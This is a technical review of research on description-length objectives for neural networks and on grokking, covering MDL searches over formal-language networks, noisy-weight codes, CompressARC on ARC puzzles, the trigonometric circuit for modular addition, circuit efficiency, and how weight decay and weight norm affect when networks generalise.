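| Language | Correct network (bits) | MDL network (bits) | MDL gap | L1 gap | L2 gap | No-penalty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
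| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The L2 penalty failed on toy English even though it shrank the weights. Their sum of squares fell from 61 to 8.2, while the description grew from 870 bits to 1,330.

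Some of MDL's advantage in the table comes from letting the search add units, which L1 and L2 penalise only through their weights. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only weights and biases to change, the Dyck-1 gaps under L1, L2 and no penalty shrank to between 1.1% and 1.3%, against 0.1% for MDL. For toy English, the gaps stayed large, at 12.7%, 39.3% and 38.4% respectively, against 0.8% for MDL.

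The correct networks for $a^n b^n$, $a^n b^n c^n$ and Dyck-1 survived under MDL, which isn't surprising because earlier MDL searches had found them. The other three languages are a fairer test because people built the networks for them by hand. The MDL search cut each of these networks to between 45% and 56% of its length, but it didn't always preserve the rule. The 414-bit network for toy English gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur.

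For Dyck-2, the search that changed only weights and biases kept a correct network and shortened it to 490 bits. The 327-bit network is 163 bits shorter and needs about 9 bits more to encode the 500 training strings, so it has the lower total even though it is wrong. At that rate, the correct network would have the lower total after about 9,300 strings. This fits the earlier experiment with 20,000 strings, in which the hand-built stack had the lower total. The correct rule therefore lies at or near the minimum of the MDL objective, but for the harder languages 500 strings are too few to make it the exact minimum.

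The percentages are a poor guide to performance on long strings. For $a^n b^n$, the test goes 1,000 steps beyond the longest training string, but strings with $n$ above 20 make up less than 0.1% of the weight. The L1 network's gap is only 0.2%, even though it gave zero probability to a correct symbol somewhere in the test. Its score would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues hadn't replaced zeros with $10^{-10}$. The Dyck gaps don't measure extrapolation to longer strings, because the test strings have at most 10 symbols, while the training strings could have up to 200.

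Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from correct weights on the three counting languages. For Dyck-1, the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% without a penalty. They used a single penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have widened the gap less. They couldn't test MDL this way because its code length isn't a smooth function of the weights.

These experiments are good evidence about the objective, but they don't show that ordinary training from random weights would reach the correct networks. Even the genetic search, which began with a correct network in its population, ran on 250 processor cores for up to 48 hours per language and penalty.

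### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp had already proposed a smooth description length. They replaced each weight with a normal distribution and let training adjust its mean and standard deviation. The description length of a weight is the KL divergence of its distribution from a prior, the same formula that the variational bottleneck applies to activations. Against a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, while one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 takes 0.46. Training can therefore shorten the description by leaving weights imprecise where the output doesn't depend on their exact values.

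Hinton and van Camp justify this with an argument called "bits back". The sender draws a precise value for each weight at random from its curve and sends it. Once the receiver has these values and the correct answers, it can repeat the training, recover the curves and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the length of the description.

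They tested this by predicting how effective peptide molecules are, with 128 measurements per molecule, 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. They divided the network's squared error by that of always guessing the average. Without a penalty, this relative error was 0.967. Tuned weight decay reduced it to 0.317, and noisy weights to 0.286. The gain over a linear formula with an L2 penalty was small, since that reached 0.291, though only with a penalty chosen on the test data.

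When Hinton and van Camp applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network gave the average answer every time. To avoid this, they began with 5% of the penalty and raised it in steps, which produced a better network. But the network that always gave the average had the lowest total description length of all, so a perfect optimiser would have chosen it. They call this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. With only 105 cases, the better network didn't save enough bits on the data to offset the bits needed to describe it under their code.

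### Codes that approach program length

Hinton and van Camp's result shows how much depends on the code, and Shaw and colleagues looked for codes with a guarantee. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, for any program that fits within a transformer's time and memory, some setting of the transformer's weights computes the same function and can be encoded in at most a constant number of bits more than the program. The constant must not depend on the program or on the transformer's size. Larger transformers can run more programs, so the lowest achievable total description length approaches the ideal set by Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant.

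To prove that these codes exist, they constructed weights that make a transformer simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The embeddings of extra tokens before the input hold the program, the number of layers sets the running time, and the context length sets the memory. All layers share the same weights, because otherwise a deeper transformer would need a longer description for the same program. A code that writes out every weight separately has no such guarantee, because its length grows with the network even when the function is simple.

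Shaw and colleagues returned to noisy weights to get a version that gradient descent can use. Their prior is a mixture of several bell curves, shared by groups of weights and adjusted during training. Suppose the prior has two narrow peaks of equal size, at −1 and 1. A weight fixed at either peak adds one bit to the description. A spare weight, which doesn't affect the output, can keep the prior's distribution and add nothing. Shaw and colleagues prove that this kind of objective can also be asymptotically optimal.

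They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the off-distribution test used strings of 21 to 40 digits. For comparison, they used a compiler to build a simple algorithm into a transformer's weights. The algorithm goes through the string one digit per layer and flips a running answer whenever the digit is 1.

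| Starting weights | Objective | Model (bits) | Training answers (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by compiler | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three fitted the training set perfectly. Since each answer is a single bit, a plain list of the training answers takes 100,000 bits. The transformer trained from random weights has a description 28 times as long as that list, while the compiled transformer's description is about 115 times shorter than the list. The objective strongly favours the right algorithm, but the optimiser did not come close to finding it from random weights. Switching from Adam, a widely used optimiser, to plain stochastic gradient descent made the fit to the training data much worse.

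To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to copy four binary digits. Weights set by hand gave a total of 99 bits. Training from random weights with the full penalty produced a model of about 3 bits that got 54% of the digits right, much like Hinton and van Camp's useless network. Here, though, the hand-set weights had shown that a far shorter total was possible, so the failure came from the optimiser. Weakening the penalty to a hundredth of its full strength gave perfect accuracy and a total of 337 bits. In the runs from random weights, the prior's separate peaks had merged into one broad peak, which means precise weights take many bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this is part of the problem.

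Researchers have had more success measuring description length than minimising it. Yang and colleagues computed their prequential bound for image classifiers on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. They didn't train networks to lower the bound, so the correlation doesn't show that doing so would help.

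### Compressing one puzzle at a time

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) got gradient descent to work with a description-length objective by changing what it compresses. Their system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, plus one input whose output is missing. The solver has two guesses to produce the missing grid exactly.

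CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle and never trains on any other. Its network has 76,000 weights and turns a noisy code $z$ into all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. The loss is the KL cost of $z$ plus the cross-entropy of the known grids:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \ln p(\text{known grids} \mid z).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and spread of the code, and training adjusts them together with the weights. The loss leaves out the missing grid, so the network could fill it in with anything. Liao and Gu hypothesise that the shortest description of the known grids will fill in the missing one according to the rule.

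After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. An ordinary image network trained only on the same puzzle's examples solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. The code for it began with 18 arrays of numbers, and the penalty removed the information from all but four. The remaining information included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table that matched each direction with a colour, which is the central part of the hidden rule. In some repeat runs the penalty also emptied one of the four, and CompressARC then usually got the answer wrong.

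These scores were always far below the best available. Liao and Gu list 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's o3 model in 2024, and 40% for a brute-force search through possible rules, though on different sets of puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that CompressARC solved 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. A 7-million-weight network called the Tiny Recursive Model solved 8%, and the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24%. Chollet and colleagues also report 54% in late 2025 for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The large models learned from vast amounts of other data, so CompressARC is mainly interesting for how much it learns from a single puzzle.

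It is less clear how much of that comes from compression. Liao and Gu engineered the network heavily for these puzzles, using the training puzzles as a guide. The network treats colours as interchangeable, handles rotated and mirrored grids alike, and has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one pixel. The ordinary image network lacked both this design and the compression objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

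The loss also has no term for the weights. Liao and Gu argue that the code and the corrections make up most of the program's length, but even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would take as much space as 25 of the largest grids written out in full. CompressARC therefore penalises the length of the code $z$, much as a variational bottleneck does, and the weights can hold whatever part of the rule the code doesn't.

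## Grokking: from a memorised table to an algorithm

Shaw and colleagues' description-length objective favoured a simple algorithm for parity, but gradient descent didn't find it when it started from random weights. In modular arithmetic, gradient descent often finds an algorithm after memorising the training data. Researchers have examined the internals of the resulting networks to see what they compute and how they change during training.

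### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting embeddings, to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Every number was a separate token, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes just before 6. They trained the network on half of all the equations and tested it on the other half.

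The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the test equations until about step 100,000, and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose until about step 100,000, so someone watching it would have had good reason to stop the run by then.

The wait before the network generalised grew quickly as the training set shrank. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and the training set held 25–30% of the table, a 1% cut in the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose at closer to the same time. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the million-step run, to show how late generalisation can begin. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

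A short formula didn't guarantee that the network would generalise. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it never did so within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a transformer computes once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

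The network treats addition as rotation. On a clock face, nine hours plus five hours takes the hand past twelve to two, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn ends where it began. The network does this on several circles at once:

1. The embedding turns each number into a point on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of this angle.
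2. The middle of the network combines the points for $a$ and $b$ into the point for their sum. If $A$ and $B$ are the angles of the two points, it uses the identities

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B,$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B.$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 when $c$ is right, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
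4. The output layer adds up these cosines over the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point for 2. The scores for the seven candidates, using the frequencies 1 and 2, are:

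| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding another widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because a single frequency gives the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

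Their evidence is stronger than a probe score because it includes interventions. When they kept only the parts of the network's outputs that belong to the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised it. They also removed the ten directions in the activations that hold the five cosines and five sines, and the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers (4.73). The network therefore has a mechanistic representation of modular addition and depends on it. However, the test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

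### What happens during the wait

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was in place at different points in training. They computed the loss using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the algorithm does alone. They also computed the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does using only what it has memorised.

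For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training pairs, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. The algorithm formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Over this period the loss using the algorithm alone began to fall, and the network did worse and worse without the algorithm. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Until then, the memorised part had probably been adding wrong scores on the test pairs.

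The sum of squared weights fell gradually while the algorithm formed and sharply during the cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regulariser.

Researchers can make these measurements only after training ends, because until then nobody knows which five frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, says that such measures typically explain a sudden jump after it happens but don't predict when it will come.

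### Circuit efficiency

A network that has memorised its training data already gets every training answer right, so it isn't obvious why more training would replace the memorised answers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation based on circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation. They suggest that weight decay favours the circuit that needs the smallest weights to produce equally confident answers.

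With weights $\theta$, the full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. More confidence takes larger logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities), and larger logits take larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. If the generalising circuit is the more efficient one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

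The network switches to the generalising circuit because that circuit is more efficient, and the switch is delayed because the circuit is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which the memorising and generalising circuits are fixed tables and training only adjusts how strongly each one counts. When the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient than the memorising circuit, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay. Real networks don't always show a delay either. In Song and Ye's runs modulo 199, only 30 of 190 transformers had a measurable delay and 157 had none.

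Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs a larger weight norm to keep its logits up as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its weight norm doesn't need to grow. This is the same comparison as between the table and the rule, with weight norm in place of bits. It implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

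To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorise, and others on so much data that the trigonometric algorithm produced over 95% of their output. The norm needed for a given logit grew with the dataset in the memorising networks and stayed the same in the generalising ones. Results varied a lot with the random initialisation, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

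### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the account is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples.

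They also predicted that the strength of weight decay wouldn't move this threshold, since it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, and most of the other tasks they tried gave the same result. Similarly, in Abudy and colleagues' experiments, a search for short descriptions turned the correct network for nested brackets into a wrong one. In both cases, there were too few training examples for compression pressure to favour the correct rule.

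Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output and leave test accuracy at an intermediate level, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, because training could also settle on one circuit. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking. In others, the plateau was temporary. One run with 1,532 examples reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped.

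Ungrokking is the better evidence, because it follows from the theory and appears reliably. It also starts from a network that already has the algorithm, so a failure to find the algorithm can't explain the result. For a network of 12,000 weights, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a minimum share of the table that the training data must cover, and identifies this threshold with the critical dataset size.

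The threshold also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% test accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". They also concede that their explanation is incomplete, since grokking can occur without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step run. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to weight decay's.

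The account may explain why Power and colleagues' network never learned $x^3 + xy^2 + y$. The whole table has only 9,409 entries, and Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, even training on all of them may not be enough to make the generalising circuit more efficient than the memorising one. Although the formula is short, a transformer may need a large weight norm to compute it. Training may instead have been too short for the generalising circuit to replace the memorising one.

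### Counting the bits in the weights

Weight norm is a poor proxy for description length, so DeMoss and colleagues set out to measure bits. To remove the noise in the weights, they first simplify the network, as far as they can without changing its training loss by more than a set tolerance:

1. Replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank, meaning one built from fewer independent directions, if that saves space.
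2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Compute the training loss again, and reject the simplified network if the loss has changed by more than the tolerance.
4. Compress what is left with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the size.

A search tries many combinations of rank and step size and keeps the smallest file. The size of that file is an upper bound on the complexity of the simplified network, 30 to 40 times tighter than the bounds from naive methods. The main results use a tolerance of 1, which in the usual units is about 1.4 of the 6.8 bits in an answer modulo 113. That is generous, but the pattern was the same at other tolerances.

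In one study, small transformers were trained to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. The complexity of the regularised networks rose while they memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation also memorised the data, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised.

Whether this rise and fall in complexity is visible depends on the compression method. With bzip2 alone, the file size was almost constant throughout training. With rounding but no rank reduction, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Much of the drop in measured complexity is therefore a drop in rank.

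DeMoss and colleagues turned this into a penalty. Every matrix has singular values, which say how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the $i$-th one in their total, the spectral entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective rank. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Adding $H$ to the loss pushes a network to rely on fewer directions.

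Networks trained with the entropy penalty had the lowest effective rank of those compared, the smallest compressed size and the shortest total description of the data. All of them grokked, but so did the networks trained with weight decay alone. DeMoss and colleagues always combined the penalty with weight decay and with noise added to the weights, so the experiment shows that the combination gives simpler networks, but it can't show that the penalty made them generalise. A network's complexity also gives a mathematical upper limit on its test error, and the penalised networks had the lowest limits. Even these were too high to guarantee anything, which DeMoss and colleagues attribute to large networks and small datasets.

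### Other measures of simplification

Different measures of complexity also fall during grokking. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) estimates how many separate linear formulas a network uses. It treats two inputs as sharing a formula if the output changes linearly along the straight line between them. In three small tasks, this count fell from when the network had fitted its training data to when it got every test answer right. The count had a simpler relationship to the test loss than the weight norm did.

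A network can become more complex for a while and still get everything right. In one of these tasks, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, the count rose again after the network had generalised, from about 15 to 20, then came back down. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network switched between treating (0,1) and (1,0) as one case and treating them as two, which would give three or four cases for each of the five digits.

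Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, looked for the same thing in a much deeper network, a 48-layer transformer. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal groups by size, so that shrinking all the weights couldn't change the result. They then cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated each block's complexity from how often small random programs produce it. The complexity stayed high for the first 1,000 steps and dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. By the end, they could skip the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. They hypothesise that simplification drives grokking, but say they haven't proved this for ordinary training.

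### Cause or sign

All of these studies find that complexity falls around the time test accuracy rises, which would also happen if generalising made networks simpler. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested whether simplification causes generalisation or the reverse by looking at the order of events and by forcing networks to be simple from the start.

The timing results come from 29 one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 97. All of them fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the matrix feeding the hidden layer fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The fall usually began before the network reached 95%, but in 28 of the 29, test accuracy had started to rise before the fall began. Networks that memorised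 and never grokked lost only 15–23% of their effective rank, compared with about 60% in those that grokked.

They then capped the rank of one matrix throughout training by writing it as a product of two narrower matrices. Writing a matrix as a product changes how training proceeds even without a cap, so the capped networks should be compared with networks that use a full-rank product. The finished algorithm needs only about 13 directions in the hidden-layer matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of the caps were high enough to allow it. The average times in the table cover only the networks that grokked.

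| Highest rank allowed | Hidden layer: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The capped networks mostly grokked later or not at all. They should have grokked sooner if low rank caused generalisation, so Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

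That is right about rank imposed from the start, but not necessarily about compression in general. Training stopped at 25,000 steps, so some of the failures may only have been slow. Each setting had only five networks, and the embedding results are erratic, with one success at rank 32 and four at rank 24. More importantly, a cap removes directions that gradient descent may need during training, even if the finished algorithm doesn't use them. A mild penalty leaves those directions available. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that a small penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights leads to grokking, provided the task has such a solution.

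Networks don't always use such a solution. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network without attention, using squared error, and it generalised perfectly without narrowing down to a few directions. It needed about 122 of its 128 directions to keep its outputs roughly unchanged, both before and after it generalised. A penalty that lowered its rank early on delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

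*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) appears to supply another counterexample, but its result doesn't show that the final weights have high rank. In a transformer that had learned both addition and multiplication, keeping only the strongest 64 of 128 directions in the change from initial to final weights reduced accuracy to chance. That change includes the removal of the random starting weights, which point in every direction, so it would have high rank even if the final weights didn't.

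In the transformers, one part of the simplification, the removal of memorised answers that interfere on new pairs, probably helps cause the rise in test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra found that the number of directions the outputs depended on fell from 27–53 per matrix to 11–17 as test accuracy rose from 16% to 95%, while the memorised components were disappearing. The later fall in effective rank looks more like a consequence than a cause. Neither change explains how the network found the algorithm, which in Nanda and colleagues' network was largely in place before the cleanup began.

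Pressure towards smaller weights is better supported as a cause of grokking than the fall in measured complexity. In the ungrokking experiments, cutting the number of training examples was enough to make the network lose a working algorithm, even though the task, the network and the weight decay stayed the same. This is evidence about which circuit survives once the network has both a memorising and a generalising one. It doesn't explain why the generalising circuit takes longer to develop, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

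## How the strength and timing of weight decay change the result

If the step size of the weights is fixed, a network can't make up for smaller weights by using finer steps. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for such networks, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

### The smallest weight norm and the shortest program

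The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layer over and over and gain one more position of working memory each time. This lets them run any program, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't do. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$ and stays below a fixed maximum. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$,

$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}.$$

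The minimum is over networks of every size that compute the function, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K$ grows. With $p = 2$, the left side is the sum of squared weights in units of $\delta^2$. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to this sum, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights.

Half of the proof turns a network with $n$ non-zero weights into a program:

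1. Delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weights. At most about $n$ neurons remain.
2. List the non-zero weights. The position of each one takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and its value takes a few more.
3. Add a program of fixed length that reads the list and runs the network.

The result is about $n \log_2 n$ bits long. It can't be shorter than the shortest program, so $n$ must be at least about $K/\log_2 K$.

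The other half turns a program into a network:

1. Take a large square grid of weights, set some of them to $\delta$ and leave the rest at zero, so that the pattern encodes the program. A single non-zero weight in a grid of 1,024 cells has 1,024 possible positions, so its position carries 10 bits.
2. Add a small circuit that goes through the grid cell by cell and copies the program into working memory.
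3. Add a circuit of fixed size that can run any program stored there.

For long programs, the two circuits add comparatively few weights, and the whole network needs only about $K/\log_2 K$ non-zero ones.

The two halves meet only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, the grid in the proof has about 375,000 non-zero weights, while $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000. Even at $2^{100}$ bits, the grid would have 36% more non-zero weights than the formula gives, although a better choice of grid could reduce the excess.

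Musat also shows that a penalty on the norm can compress almost as well as choosing the shortest program, if the penalty has the right strength and training reaches the global optimum. The right strength is proportional to the logarithm of the best possible total description length, so a rough estimate of that length is enough. If the length is a million bits, an estimate that is off by a factor of ten changes the strength by only about 17%.

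Reaching the optimum is the harder condition, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens during training. No training method can always reach the optimum. If one did, the norm of the trained network would give an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity that no algorithm can compute. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, for example, the optimiser missed a far shorter solution. The theorem makes weight decay a reasonable way to look for short programs, but experiments are needed to show what it finds.

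### Too little decay and too much

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 820,000 weights to add modulo 97, using half of all pairs. The 210 runs used the same training recipe with 13 strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Networks memorised and almost never grokked |
| 0.1 to 2.0 | 90–100% of networks grokked, after 1,090 epochs at 0.1 and 83 at 2.0 |
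| 10 | Training collapsed, with identical patterns in all attention heads |

The lower boundary has a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020, but it applies only to this set-up. When Verma pooled four arithmetic operations, the boundary for the same transformer was about 0.008. A network without attention needed 0.051 for addition. The upper limit also varies, since at a decay of 1.0 the small transformer grokked reliably, while one with 85 million weights collapsed by epoch 3,000.

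The lower boundary probably also depends on the length of training, since Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a waiting time before generalisation proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of decay. Halving the decay therefore doubles the wait, and below some strength a run of fixed length ends before the network generalises.

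Their theory also explains why training continues to change a network that already gets every training answer right. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their exact targets. In a simplified two-layer network, the fraction of each component of the target that remains missing is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the output along that component, and $\lambda$ is the decay in matching units. If $\lambda = 0.01$, a component with $\Lambda = 1$ falls short by 2%, and one with $\Lambda = 0.02$ falls short by 50%. The components that the network represents worst therefore leave the largest errors, and further training on those errors strengthens these components. In modular addition, the components are waves like those in the trigonometric algorithm.

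Weight decay also weakens the components directly. If it is too strong, they end up too weak for the network to answer new pairs correctly. If it is stronger still, the network can't fit even the training data.

Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 small networks that added modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and decay. The time at which generalisation began followed the predicted $1/(\eta\lambda)$, as it did in 1,890 transformers that don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. This is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence for the explanation, because linear models cited in the paper have the same timing without learning any new features, and because the researchers fitted the constants in their boundary curves to the observed boundaries.

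A network that has grokked can also stop generalising later. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs. At a weight decay of 0.1, all five networks still generalised at the end, but at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, four, three and four out of five did, respectively. In one run, test accuracy fell to 46%. Five runs per setting are too few to say whether stronger decay makes this loss more likely.

### Holding the weight norm constant

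These experiments vary weight decay, which changes both the weight norm and the course of training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) set the norm directly. They first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 with ordinary weight decay. The norm rose during memorisation and then fell, and the networks grokked when it reached about 55. This value hardly changed when the training set grew from 30% to 65% of all pairs.

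They then repeated the runs from the same starting weights. After memorisation, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives median times from 16 runs per value, at the lowest learning rate they tried.

| Norm held at | Relative to the free-training value | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
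| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at all four values, so no particular norm is necessary. The wait followed

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the norm relative to its free-training value. An increase of 0.1 in $\rho$ roughly doubles the wait, though the growth slows at the highest norms. One exponent fitted four tasks with moduli from 41 to 71. By comparison, an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2.

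Networks whose norm was held at the free-training value grokked at about the usual time, so rescaling alone doesn't explain the delay. Rescaling once also had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back. The experiment is strong causal evidence that a persistently high norm delays grokking in these networks.

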